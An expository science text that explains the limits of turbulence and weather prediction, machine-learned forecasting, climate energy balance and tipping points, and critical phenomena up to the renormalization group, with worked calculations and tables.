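In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the cascade limits how far ahead a flow can be forecast, and that better measurements can hardly extend this limit. His argument depends on how turnover times shrink as eddies get smaller.

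Suppose a forecaster knows the position and speed of every eddy except the very smallest. Because eddies constantly disturb one another, the forecast for eddies twice as large goes wrong after about one of their turnover times. Those eddies then spoil the forecast for eddies twice as large again, and so on up to the largest. The turnover time is proportional to ℓ^(2/3), so halving an eddy's size multiplies its turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. If the error starts in infinitely small eddies and τ_L is the turnover time of the largest, the total is

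T = τ_L (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = τ_L/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 τ_L.

There are infinitely many steps, but they shorten so quickly that their total duration is finite. The kilometre-wide eddies in the example above have a turnover time of almost five minutes, so they become unpredictable after about 13 minutes.

| Largest eddies the forecaster cannot measure | Time until kilometre-wide eddies become unpredictable |
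|---|---|
| 125 metres | 9.9 minutes |
| 16 metres | 12.3 minutes |
| 2 metres | 13.0 minutes |
| 24 centimetres | 13.1 minutes |
| Infinitely small | 13.2 minutes |

The horizon formula T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ) fails for turbulence because turbulence has no single growth rate λ. Errors in eddies of size ℓ grow at a rate of about 1/τ, where τ is the eddies' turnover time, and this rate rises without limit as the eddies get smaller. Each eightfold improvement in spatial resolution therefore adds only a quarter as much forecast time as the one before, whereas in ordinary chaos each thousandfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount.

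Lorenz concluded that some formally deterministic fluids are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems" (quoted by Bandak and colleagues). He used an approximate statistical model of two-dimensional flow, and his conclusion depends on the energy spectrum, E(k). If E(k) fell as k⁻³, eddies of every size would have the same turnover time. Each halving of the scale of the initial error would then extend the prediction by the same amount, so there would be no finite limit to how far ahead the flow could be predicted.

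Real eddies also get no smaller than η. In this atmosphere, the smallest ones turn over in about 0.02 seconds, and errors too slight to disrupt them grow exponentially, as in ordinary chaos. If such an error multiplies by e in every turnover, making it 1,000 times smaller extends the forecast by 6.9 turnovers, or 0.13 seconds. If the error grew ten times more slowly, the gain would still be only a little over a second. A precise enough measurement could therefore extend the forecast by any amount, but no realistic one would extend it noticeably.

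### Noise from molecules

Even with perfect instruments and no stray disturbances, the random motion of molecules would be enough to start an error. A cube of air as wide as the smallest eddies in this example, about half a millimetre, holds around 4 × 10¹⁵ molecules. Their motion gives the whole cube a random velocity of about √(kT/m), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and m is the mass of the cube. This comes to 5 micrometres per second. The eddy moves some 6,000 times faster, at about 3 centimetres per second, but an error that grows by a factor of e in every turnover would match that speed in fewer than nine turnovers, or less than a fifth of a second.

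In 1979 the mathematical physicist David Ruelle studied how turbulence amplifies molecular fluctuations exponentially. Bandak and colleagues asked whether the resulting errors spread to the largest eddies. They added a random stress to the Navier–Stokes equations to represent the molecular fluctuations. Full simulations of these modified equations had reached Reynolds numbers of only about 500 for nearly incompressible flow, so the team used a much simpler model called Sabra.

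The Sabra model represents the eddies of each size with one complex number, and each size is half the one before. Each number changes according to the numbers for nearby sizes, the viscosity and the random noise, while a steady force acts on the largest sizes. Going from a kilometre to half a millimetre takes about 21 halvings, so a couple of dozen numbers can replace the 6 × 10¹⁸ grid points. The team repeated the simulation many times from the same starting state, changing only the noise.

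The runs were identical without noise but drifted apart when it was added, beginning with the smallest eddies. Bandak and colleagues examined eddies about 4 millimetres wide at Reynolds numbers spanning almost a hundredfold range. As the Reynolds number rose, the noise became weaker relative to the flow, but the differences between runs settled into a fixed distribution instead of disappearing. The spread of that distribution was 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than the noise could cause directly at that size.

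For eddies wider than about 10 centimetres, the variance between runs reached half its maximum after 3.4 turnover times, which is about two seconds for a 10-centimetre eddy, ten seconds for a metre-wide one and 17 minutes for a kilometre-wide one. The doubling argument gave a figure of the same order, 2.7 turnover times.

The noise would have to be extremely weak to make no difference. The largest eddies turn over √Re times more slowly than the smallest, or about 15,000 times here. An error that grows by a factor of e with each turnover of the smallest eddies must start below roughly e^(−15,000), a decimal point followed by about 6,500 zeros, to stay small for even one turnover of the largest. Thermal noise in the atmosphere is far above that threshold, with a strength of about 2.6 × 10⁻³⁹ in the team's units.

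Two different kinds of noise led to the same final distribution. The noise determines which flow occurs but hardly affects the statistics, much as a player's exact habits do not affect the odds of red on the roulette wheel. In other simulations that Bandak and colleagues cite, molecular noise did not change the long-run statistics of eddies larger than η.

The main weakness is the model, which has no positions or shapes and so cannot represent one eddy wrapping around another. Both starting states also already had energy at every size, whereas a smooth flow would first have to develop small eddies. Bandak and colleagues call it an open question whether the effect occurs in real fluids. Other models also support the finding that errors spread from small eddies to large ones, but the exact figure of 3.4 turnovers may not apply to air.

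### Violent events and Kolmogorov's exponents

Kolmogorov was slightly wrong to assume that the average rate of energy transfer is enough. The physicist Lev Landau objected early on that the rate varies from place to place. In real turbulence, much of the dissipation happens in small, violent regions with calmer fluid between them, a pattern called intermittency.

Rare violent regions have little effect on some averages but dominate others. If a tenth of the fluid transfers energy at ten times the average rate and the rest transfers none, the effect depends on which power of δu is averaged. Since δu is about (εr)^(1/3), the average of (δu)² depends on the average of ε^(2/3), which is 0.1 × 10^(2/3), or 46 per cent of its value in a uniform flow. The average of (δu)³ depends on the average of ε, which does not change. The average of (δu)⁶ depends on the average of ε², which is 0.1 × 10², or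 ten times its value in a uniform flow.

If eddies divide their energy unevenly each time they break up, the unevenness multiplies down the cascade and is greatest at small sizes. Kolmogorov's theory predicts that the average of |δu|ᵖ is proportional to r^(p/3), where δu is the difference in velocity between two points a distance r apart. The unevenness, called intermittency, should change this exponent for every power except the third, where the four-fifths law fixes it. Fabien Anselmet and colleagues measured such departures from p/3 in a turbulent jet and a duct in 1984, and later experiments gave similar values.

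| Power p | Kolmogorov's exponent, p/3 | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | about 0.70 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.33 | about 1.28 |
| 6 | 2 | about 1.78 |
| 8 | 2.67 | about 2.2 |

The spectrum depends on p = 2, where the discrepancy grows to only about 25 per cent over a thousandfold range of sizes. This is hard to see on a graph that spans many powers of ten. For p = 8, the discrepancy over the same range is a factor of about 25. Kolmogorov's law therefore describes the energy of typical eddies well but is unreliable for the most violent gusts.

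In the 1980s the physicists Giorgio Parisi and Uriel Frisch found a way to describe these departures. According to CNRS News' *Order within disorder* (2022), their research followed cascade models that Benoît Mandelbrot had published in 1972. Kolmogorov's theory has δu proportional to r^(1/3) everywhere. Parisi and Frisch let δu be proportional to rʰ, where h differs from place to place. The points with a given h form a fractal set of dimension D(h), which can be less than 3. A small region of size r then has a probability of about r^(3 − D(h)) of containing such a point, and these points contribute

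(rʰ)ᵖ × r^(3 − D(h)) = r^(ph + 3 − D(h))

to the average of |δu|ᵖ. When r is small, the smallest exponent gives the largest contribution, so the measured exponent should be the minimum of ph + 3 − D(h) over all values of h.

For example, suppose that h is 1/3 in most of the fluid, where D is 3, and 1/4 on a sparser set, where D is 2.75. For p = 2, most of the fluid gives an exponent of 0.67 and the sparse set gives 0.75. The smaller exponent dominates, so the sparse set has little effect. For p = 6, the exponents are 2 and 1.75, so the sparse set dominates. It also dominates for p = 8, with an exponent of 2.25. The dominant exponents are close to the measured ones, but only because h and D for the sparse set were chosen to fit.

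The full theory, called multifractal because it allows a whole range of h, has the same difficulty. It explains how one flow can have many exponents, but it doesn't explain their values because it doesn't predict the curve D(h). Researchers have to infer the curve from measurements or make further assumptions about the violent regions.

### The missing derivation

Nobody has derived the −5/3 spectrum or the measured exponents from the Navier–Stokes equations. These equations determine how the full velocity field evolves, but averaging them does not produce a closed set of equations. The equation for the average velocity contains the average product of two velocity fluctuations, the equation for that product contains products of three, and so on without end. Boltzmann cut a similar chain for gases by assuming that molecules about to collide are independent. But neighbouring eddies interact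 constantly, and no one has found an equally good assumption for them.

Despite this gap, computer simulations that use only the Navier–Stokes equations produce both a nearly −5/3 spectrum and intermittency, though at lower Reynolds numbers than the atmosphere's. Turbulence therefore seems to be weakly emergent.

In an AI-generated proof, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity in finite time. The construction uses a smooth outside force to drive the fluid's speed to infinity. The proof has passed a formal check in the programming language Lean, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), but in December the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still referred to "claims" that the problem was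 settled. The flow is too contrived for physicists to learn anything from it about the statistics of ordinary turbulence.

Engineers work around the missing theory with approximate models and extensive testing. Beroz, whose company specialises in turbulence, told Kovac that a new aeroplane can take ten years and $30 billion to develop. He estimated that about half of that time and money goes on physical prototypes and wind-tunnel tests, because the software is not good enough to replace them.

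## Weather and climate

"Weather" usually means the state of the atmosphere at a given moment, and "climate" its statistics over a long period. Predicting one is very different from predicting the other. Nobody can say today whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January, even though the same turbulent air is involved in both cases.

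### Lorenz's model of convection

In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), published six years before his argument about eddies, Edward Lorenz studied a layer of fluid heated from below. Warm fluid rises, cools at the top and sinks, so the layer rolls over like a conveyor belt. Lorenz described this motion with three numbers. The speed and direction of the rolling is x, the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid is y, and z measures how far the rolling has distorted the steady fall in temperature with height. They obey

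dx/dt = 10(y − x),

dy/dt = x(r − z) − y,

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z,

where r is the strength of the heating. When r is 28, the fluid rolls one way for a while, speeding up and slowing down, and then reverses. The number of swings between reversals never settles into a repeating pattern. A small error in the starting state roughly doubles with each swing, so an error of one part in a million ruins the forecast after about 20 swings.

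Some averages are exact even though x is unpredictable. In the long run x² and z neither grow nor shrink, so their average rates of change are zero. The third equation then gives ⟨xy⟩ = (8/3)⟨z⟩. Multiplying the first equation by x gives ⟨xy⟩ = ⟨x²⟩. Therefore

⟨x²⟩ = (8/3)⟨z⟩.

In a long simulation, ⟨z⟩ is about 23.5 and ⟨x²⟩ is about 63, as the formula requires. The fluid also spends half its time rolling in each direction, because changing the signs of both x and y leaves the equations unchanged.

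### Two kinds of prediction

Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, distinguished two kinds of prediction for such a system. Predictions of the first kind describe which states will follow from the present state, and in what order. Predictions of the second kind describe how the long-run statistics would change if outside conditions changed, for example if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled.

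In the convection model, predicting the next reversal requires knowing x, y and z very precisely. But long runs from almost any starting state, at two values of r, show how stronger heating changes the average of z.

Some climate predictions, like weather forecasts, start from the present state. Sea surface temperature changes slowly, so if a warm patch of ocean makes a wet winter more likely, forecasters can predict that higher chance without predicting individual storms. Lorenz noted that people who ask about the next century want to know what will actually happen, including any natural drift in the climate. If forecasters can't predict that, people might have to settle for knowing what effect carbon dioxide would have.

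### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Lorenz estimated that errors in the smallest motions would, within about a day, cause errors of one degree and one metre per second in the larger ones. If these errors double every three days, a one-degree error reaches eight degrees nine days later. Allowing for slower growth near the end, he put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at a few weeks.

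Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe the process in three stages:

1. Storms and heavy rain amplify a tiny error so quickly that within 6 to 12 hours the forecast clouds bear no relation to the real ones.
2. Waves and outflowing air carry the error away from the storms, and the Earth's rotation turns it into errors in larger swirls.
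3. These errors keep growing until, after about two weeks, they affect even the largest weather patterns.

Researchers ran ICON, a physics-based model developed partly by the German Weather Service, with errors in the starting conditions ranging from their current size down to a thousandth of it. At first, reducing the errors extended the range of useful forecasts as the horizon formula predicts. Below about a tenth of the current size, smaller errors grew faster, so each further reduction extended the range by less.

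The energy spectrum of the winds helps to explain this. At scales above about 400 kilometres, energy falls with wavenumber k roughly as k⁻³, which by Lorenz's argument would set no finite limit on how far ahead the weather can be forecast. At smaller scales it falls more slowly, as k^(−5/3), and the same argument gives a finite limit.

Estimates of the horizon depend on what counts as a failed forecast. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) reviews several estimates, and the table also includes the ICON result.

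| Measure | Horizon |
|---|---|
| ICON: spread between forecasts reaches a quarter of its maximum, however small the starting error | 12–13 days |
| Skill outside the tropics with starting errors ten times smaller than today's | about 15 days |
| Errors stop growing in detailed simulations, outside the tropics | 17 days |
| Errors stop growing in detailed simulations, in the tropics | over 20 days |
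| Some skill remains in the average of many forecasts | about 23 days |

### Forecasting with ensembles

Forecasters can't know the starting state of the atmosphere exactly, so they run many forecasts from slightly different ones. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts uses 50, with differences that reflect the uncertainty in its observations. If 35 of them bring rain to Paris on Friday, the chance of rain is about 70 per cent, provided that such forecasts are followed by rain about 70 per cent of the time. The spread of the forecasts also shows which weeks are unusually hard to predict. In *Predictability of Weather and Climate* (2006), Tim Palmer argues that the basic quantity to predict, for climate as well as weather, is a probability distribution.

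*Predictability and Chaos* (2003), an encyclopaedia article, makes the surprising claim that judging single forecasts by their squared error would lead forecasters to reject a perfect model. Let V be the variance of the temperature around its seasonal average, and let c be the correlation between the forecast departures from that average and the real ones. A forecast whose swings are as large as the real ones has an average squared error of

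V + V − 2cV = 2V(1 − c).

Forecasting the seasonal average every day gives an error of V. The perfect model does worse than this when c falls below one half. Forecasters commonly treat a correlation of 0.6, slightly above that threshold, as the limit of useful skill.

Averaging a large ensemble of forecasts from a perfect model halves the mean squared error, from 2V(1 − c) for a single forecast to V(1 − c), where V is the variance of the weather variable and c is the correlation between a single forecast and the outcome. When c is 0.3, the error falls from 1.4V to 0.7V. But the average is smoother than the weather on any real day, because storms that appear in different places in different forecasts mostly cancel.

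### Machine-learned forecasts

Since about 2022, artificial neural networks have rivalled the best physics-based weather models. Developers usually train them on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. The network uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state 6 to 24 hours later, and feeding each prediction back in gives a longer forecast. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that such networks can beat physics-based models on common measures for up to 10 days, and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

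An early test showed that good forecasts don't require realistic error growth. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) compared ICON with Pangu-Weather, a neural network from Huawei. With starting errors of today's size, the two behaved similarly. With starting errors 1,000 times smaller, the variance among ICON's forecasts after three days was about 100,000 times that among Pangu's. Taken literally, Pangu's results would mean that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

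In 2026 Selz and Craig tested six networks, including a hybrid that calculates large-scale winds from physical equations. None reproduced the whole process. Errors did grow quickly at first in several networks, but this growth came from numerical noise spread around the globe and had little to do with rain. It disappeared in two of them when the team used a different type of processor.

Chen and colleagues then examined four networks designed to produce ensembles. Errors did move to larger scales, but the networks poorly reproduced the fast early growth at small scales. Three had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but lacked the expected transfer of energy between scales. The comparison used forecasts from only one starting date, so the results might differ somewhat in other weather.

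Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the training data explain both why the networks forecast so well and why they lack the butterfly effect. These coarse-grained data leave out small, fast motions, but a network can still learn the average effect of those motions on larger ones without learning the rapid error growth they cause.

The team tested this on another of Lorenz's models, which couples 8 slow variables to 256 fast ones. When they trained a network only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, its errors grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the full system. Networks trained on the full system behaved much more like the model's actual equations, including their rapid error growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

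Pangu showed a similar trade-off. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that advances one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days but had more realistic error growth. This comparison is less clean because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps each day, and each step can add error. Smooth output can't be the whole explanation either, because ICON still showed a predictability limit when Selz and Craig ran it on a grid so coarse that its winds were about as smooth as the networks'.

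### Skill beyond 30 days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim asked whether better starting states could carry a forecast past the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, and worked backwards from weather that had already happened:

1. They ran a forecast from the ERA5 starting state and measured its error against what happened next.
2. They calculated how a small change to each number in the starting state would alter that error.
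3. They adjusted the starting state to reduce the error and repeated the process many times, gradually lengthening the forecast.

This reduced the average squared error at ten days by 86 per cent for 732 starting times in 2020. In 61 forecasts optimised over 32 days, the correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and some skill remained at 33 days.

These forecasts required knowledge of the weather they were predicting. GraphCast is chaotic, so someone who knows how the weather turned out can bring the forecast close to it by making small changes to the starting state. The changes may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

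They argue that the corrections also contain real information about the atmosphere. On average, the changes strengthened the tropical circulation, which other evidence suggests ERA5 underestimates, and they were about as large as typical errors in starting states. They also suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly. That is possible, but a network in which small errors don't grow rapidly is poor evidence that they don't in the atmosphere. The experiment shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month from some starting state, but nobody has shown how to find that state in time to make a forecast.

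### Prediction without an explanation

Machine-learned models can forecast the weather without much explanation, whereas the fall of Poincaré's cone, balanced on its tip, could be explained but not predicted. The version of GraphCast in this experiment has about 37 million adjustable numbers. Anyone with a copy can read them all, but they won't learn from them why a storm will turn north.

This may not matter for tomorrow's rain, since forecasters can check the network against thousands of past days. It matters more when conditions fall outside the range of those days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite studies in which networks failed to forecast unprecedented extremes. But a network can sometimes forecast an event that is unprecedented in one region if it was trained on a similar event in another, as seems to have happened with Dubai's record rainfall in 2024.

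In one experiment, researchers trained neural networks to run backwards and infer yesterday's weather from today's. One stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Changing today's weather wouldn't change yesterday's, so a network can predict very well from a relationship that nobody could use to intervene. On Woodward's account, that relationship doesn't explain yesterday's weather, because an explanation needs a relationship that would still hold under an intervention.

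Physics-based forecasts aren't transparent either, since no one can follow billions of calculations. But a meteorologist can remove a mountain range from the model, see where the rain moves and give a physical reason to trust the result. Neural networks have passed some tests of this kind too. The two approaches therefore differ in degree, and they differ most on questions about conditions absent from the training data, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide.

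### The Earth's energy balance

Conservation of energy applies whatever the level of carbon dioxide. The Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc of area πR², where R is its radius, and radiates heat from its whole surface, 4πR². Sunlight arrives at S = 1,361 watts per square metre, and the Earth reflects a fraction a of about 0.30. An ideal radiator at temperature T emits sT⁴ watts per square metre, where s is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. If the energy coming in equals the energy going out,

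πR²S(1 − a) = 4πR²sT⁴.

1. Dividing by 4πR² gives the average absorbed sunlight, 1,361 × 0.70/4 = 238 watts per square metre.
2. Dividing by s gives T⁴ = 4.2 × 10⁹.
3. The fourth root is about 255 K, or −18°C.

The Earth's surface averages about 288 K, or 15°C, rather than 255 K, because greenhouse gases absorb heat from the surface and send part of it back down. If a single layer of air let all the sunlight through but absorbed all the heat from below, it would have to radiate 238 watts per square metre upwards and 238 downwards. The surface would then receive twice as much energy as it would without the layer and warm to 255 × 2^(1/4), or 303 K. The real surface is cooler than this because the atmosphere lets some heat escape directly and rising air carries heat upwards. The figure of 255 K assumes that the Earth would reflect as much sunlight without greenhouse gases as it does now, although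 much of the reflection comes from clouds, which would not exist without water vapour.

A one-degree rise at 255 K increases the outgoing heat by 4sT³, or about 3.7 watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide initially reduces the outgoing heat by about 3.9 watts, so the planet would have to warm by about one degree to restore the balance. But warming also adds water vapour, another greenhouse gas, and melts reflective ice. If such effects reduce the extra heat lost per degree from 3.7 to 1.3 watts, the warming rises to three degrees. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave three degrees as its best estimate in 2021, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 degrees. Clouds account for much of the uncertainty.

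Let F be the initial imbalance, κ the extra heat lost per degree of warming and C the heat needed to warm the system by one degree. The warming T′ then follows approximately

C dT′/dt = F − κT′.

This description is nearly closed. Winds and currents don't appear in it because the heat they move between regions cancels in the global total. As long as κ is positive, warming shrinks the imbalance that caused it. With κ at 1.3 and the top 100 metres of ocean setting C, most of the adjustment takes about seven years, though the deep ocean keeps warming for centuries. The pressure of a gas is steady because the gas has so many molecules, but the regularity here comes mainly from conservation of energy and the extra heat that a warmer planet radiates.

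### One model, a hundred histories

Climate scientists can test how much chaos matters by running one model many times under the same outside conditions. The Climate Data Gateway, an archive of model output, describes a 100-member ensemble that includes 20 runs from each of four starting states. The runs in each group of 20 began with random temperature differences of around 10⁻¹⁴ K. A difference that small reaches 10 K after only about 50 doublings, so the runs soon have completely different weather.

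Runs of this kind agree closely about global warming but can disagree about regional trends over several decades, because yearly temperatures vary more in one region than in the global average. If yearly temperatures scatter independently around a steady trend with standard deviation d, the change measured over n years has a standard deviation of roughly d√(12/n). Suppose that outside conditions cause 1.5 degrees of warming everywhere in 50 years. For the global average, with d at 0.1 degrees, nearly all runs would warm by between 1.4 and 1.6 degrees. For one region's winters, with d at 2 degrees, most runs would show a change between −0.5 and 3.5 degrees, and about one in sixteen would show cooling over the 50 years. Slow changes in the ocean make real years less independent, which tends to widen the spread.

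The Earth has only one history, so a region's past trend can differ from a model's average without the model being wrong. Better models won't remove this uncertainty, which accounts for roughly half of the disagreement between models about the next 50 years over North America and Europe.

Ensembles also help define climate while it is changing. Lorenz defined climate by the statistics of weather over a long period, but if carbon dioxide rises during that period, the statistics mix several climates. Drótos and colleagues (2015) instead use an ensemble of model runs that differ only in their starting states. The climate of 2050 is then the range of weather across all the runs in 2050.

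### Abrupt shifts

The energy-balance equation assumes that the climate responds smoothly. Lorenz also considered what he called almost intransitive systems, whose statistics stay the same for a long time and then shift to another pattern. He mentioned a conjecture that ice ages and the warm periods between them might be an example. A short simulation of such a system may sample only one pattern, which makes it a poor guide to the effect of changed conditions.

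The Atlantic's overturning circulation may have a threshold of this kind. Warm, salty water flows north near the surface, then cools and sinks because cold, salty water is dense. Rain and melting ice dilute the northern water. If the flow weakens, it brings less salt north, so the northern water becomes less dense and the flow weakens further.

In 1961 the American oceanographer Henry Stommel represented this with two connected boxes of water. In a simplified version, the flow is q = 1 − m, where the 1 stands for the pull of the temperature difference and m for the opposing effect of the difference in salt. Fresh water enters the northern box at a rate f, and the flow removes the salt difference at a rate qm. Setting the two equal gives f = q(1 − q), so the strong circulation has

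q = ½ + √(¼ − f).

| Fresh water, f | Flow, q |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.26 | −0.21 (reversed) |

Raising the freshwater input f from 0 to 0.10 weakens the flow by only 11 per cent. Near 0.25, a tiny increase reverses the flow, because the square root no longer has a real value and the strong circulation no longer exists. Reducing f to 0.20 afterwards doesn't restore the old flow, since the reversed circulation is also stable there. In this model, f has to fall back to zero before the old flow returns. Between 0 and 0.25, the large-scale flow therefore depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Someone who knew f only to within 5 per cent could predict the flow well at 0.10 but couldn't predict its direction at 0.25.

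The real Atlantic is far more complicated than Stommel's two boxes, and nobody knows how close its circulation is to a threshold. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated that it would collapse around the middle of the century, with a 95 per cent range of 2025 to 2095. They assumed that the circulation was approaching a threshold like Stommel's, and they used sea-surface temperatures as a substitute for measurements of the flow because scientists have measured it continuously only since 2004.

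## Magnets and boiling liquids near the critical point

Water in an open pan also changes abruptly at a threshold. At 100°C it boils into steam about 1,600 times less dense. Under higher pressure, water boils at a higher temperature, where the liquid is less dense and the steam is denser, so the jump in density is smaller. The jump disappears at water's critical point, 374°C and about 218 times atmospheric pressure, where liquid and steam become identical. Carbon dioxide's critical point is at 31°C and 73 atmospheres.

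A magnet has a critical point too. An iron bar loses its magnetisation as it warms, until none is left at about 770°C. In 1895 the French physicist Pierre Curie noticed that his curves of magnetisation against temperature for nickel resembled those of density against temperature for carbon dioxide. There was no obvious reason for the curves to be similar, since the atoms in nickel sit in a crystal and influence one another through their electrons, while molecules of carbon dioxide fly about and collide.

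### The same exponent in different materials

Physicists describe a transition of this kind by an order parameter, a quantity that is zero above the critical temperature, T_c, and grows below it. For a magnet it is the magnetisation. For a fluid it is the difference in density between the liquid and the vapour. Just below T_c, the order parameter is proportional to

(1 − T/T_c)^β,

where T is the absolute temperature and β is a number called a critical exponent.

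In 1945 the British chemist E. A. Guggenheim compared data for several fluids, including argon, xenon and methane. The University of Rhode Island's *Law of corresponding states* gives his fit as

(ρ_liquid − ρ_vapour)/ρ_c = 3.5 (1 − T/T_c)^(1/3),

where ρ_c is the density at the critical point. At 1 per cent below the critical temperature, the two densities therefore differ by 75 per cent of ρ_c. The older equation of Johannes van der Waals, which corrects the ideal gas law for the size and attraction of molecules, has β = ½ and gives a difference of only 40 per cent.

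Magnets whose atoms prefer to point along a single axis have almost the same exponent as fluids. In 1962 Peter Heller and George Benedek measured 0.335 in manganese fluoride, where the order parameter is the magnetisation of one of two interleaved sets of atoms. The best modern calculations give 0.326 for both kinds of material.

The agreement between fluids extends beyond the exponent. In *Critical-point universality and fluids* (1977), Levelt Sengers, Hocken and Sengers plotted pressure, density and temperature data for helium-3, helium-4, xenon, carbon dioxide and water in suitably scaled units, and the data for all five fell on one curve. Physicists call this universality, meaning that systems with different parts have the same large-scale behaviour.

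### Why the simplest theory gives one half

Mean-field theory, the simplest theory of a magnet, assumes that each atom responds to the average magnetisation of the whole magnet and ignores what its own neighbours are doing. If the atoms can only point up or down, and m is the magnetisation as a fraction of its maximum, then

m = tanh(mT_c/T).

1. For small x, tanh x is about x − x³/3. Close to the critical point, this gives m ≈ mT_c/T − m³/3.
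2. Dividing by m and rearranging gives m² ≈ 3(T_c/T − 1), which is about 3(1 − T/T_c).
3. Taking the square root gives β = ½.

The Soviet physicist Lev Landau showed in 1937 that mean-field theories all give the same exponent, whatever the material. They therefore predict universality, but the exponent they give is wrong.

The error comes from ignoring fluctuations. In an ordinary gas, the molecules are nearly independent and their fluctuations mostly cancel. Near a critical point, neighbours are strongly correlated, and patches of high or low density form, with sizes up to the correlation length, ξ. When the patches are about as wide as a wavelength of light, they scatter the light and the clear fluid turns milky. As the temperature T approaches T_c, ξ grows as |T − T_c|^(−ν), where ν is a second critical exponent.

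In *Theories of Matter*, Kadanoff (2010) finds it ironic that Landau criticised Kolmogorov's theory of turbulence for neglecting fluctuations, since Landau's own theory of critical points fails for the same reason. In models like this one, fluctuations dominate in four or fewer dimensions.

### The Ising model

In the 1920s Wilhelm Lenz and his student Ernst Ising devised a model of a magnet that does include fluctuations. Each site of a grid holds a "spin" that points either up or down, and only neighbouring spins interact. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

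exp[K × (aligned neighbouring pairs − opposed neighbouring pairs)],

where the coupling K is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature. On a square grid with K = 0.44, a spin is about 34 times more likely to agree with four aligned neighbours than to oppose them.

The model also describes a fluid if "up" means that a small cell of space contains a molecule and "down" means that it is empty. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang showed in 1952 that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. Magnetisation then corresponds to density, which partly explains the resemblance Curie noticed. But real molecules don't sit in cells, and a real fluid lacks the model's exact symmetry between full and empty, so a full explanation must also show why these differences don't matter.

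Lars Onsager solved the model exactly for a square grid in the 1940s. The critical coupling is ½ ln(1 + √2), or 0.441, and ν is 1. Nobody has found an exact solution in three dimensions.

### Removing spins

The renormalization group is a method for finding out how a system looks at larger and larger scales. Leo Kadanoff proposed in 1966 that one could replace blocks of spins with single spins, and Kenneth Wilson turned the idea into a general theory in 1971. The procedure has four steps:

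1. Group the spins into blocks, or remove some of them, so that fewer remain.
2. Find the couplings between the remaining spins that reproduce their original probabilities.
3. Shrink the picture so that neighbouring spins are one unit apart again. If the spacing had doubled, the correlation length in these units halves.
4. Repeat.

In a one-dimensional chain, this can be done exactly. Consider a spin that sits between two others. If its neighbours agree, its two possible directions contribute e^(2K) + e^(−2K), or 2 cosh 2K. If they disagree, the contributions are 1 + 1 = 2. Removing the middle spin therefore makes its neighbours cosh 2K times more likely to agree than to disagree. A direct coupling K′ between them would give a ratio of e^(2K′), so

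K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K.

K′ is always smaller than K, so repeated steps shrink the coupling towards zero. A chain therefore can't stay magnetised at any temperature above absolute zero.

Two dimensions are harder. MIT's *The Niemeijer–van Leeuwen Cumulant Approximation* shows that removing a spin from a square grid creates diagonal couplings between its four neighbours, as well as a coupling that involves all four at once. Each further step creates more. Alexander Migdal and Kadanoff avoided this with a bold approximation. They moved the links that were in the way onto the links that would remain, which doubled the strength of those links from K to 2K. They could then use the rule for a chain:

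K′ = ½ ln cosh 4K.

The table applies this rule to two starting couplings that differ by about 3 per cent.

| Steps | Width represented by one grid spacing | Coupling, starting at 0.300 | Coupling, starting at 0.310 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.292 | 0.320 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.269 | 0.348 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.211 | 0.437 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.096 | 0.745 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.005 | 1.943 |

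In the third column, distant regions of the magnet end up almost independent, so it has no overall magnetisation, while in the fourth they end up firmly aligned. The dividing value is K* = 0.305, where K′ equals K. At this fixed point, the magnet looks the same after every step because it has patches of all sizes, so this is the approximation's critical point.

The correlation-length exponent depends on how fast couplings move away from the fixed point:

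1. The slope of the rule at K* is 2 tanh 4K*, or 1.679, so each step multiplies a small deviation from K* by 1.679.
2. Each step also halves the correlation length.
3. Since ξ is proportional to the deviation to the power −ν, 1.679^(−ν) = ½.
4. Therefore ν = ln 2/ln 1.679 = 1.34.

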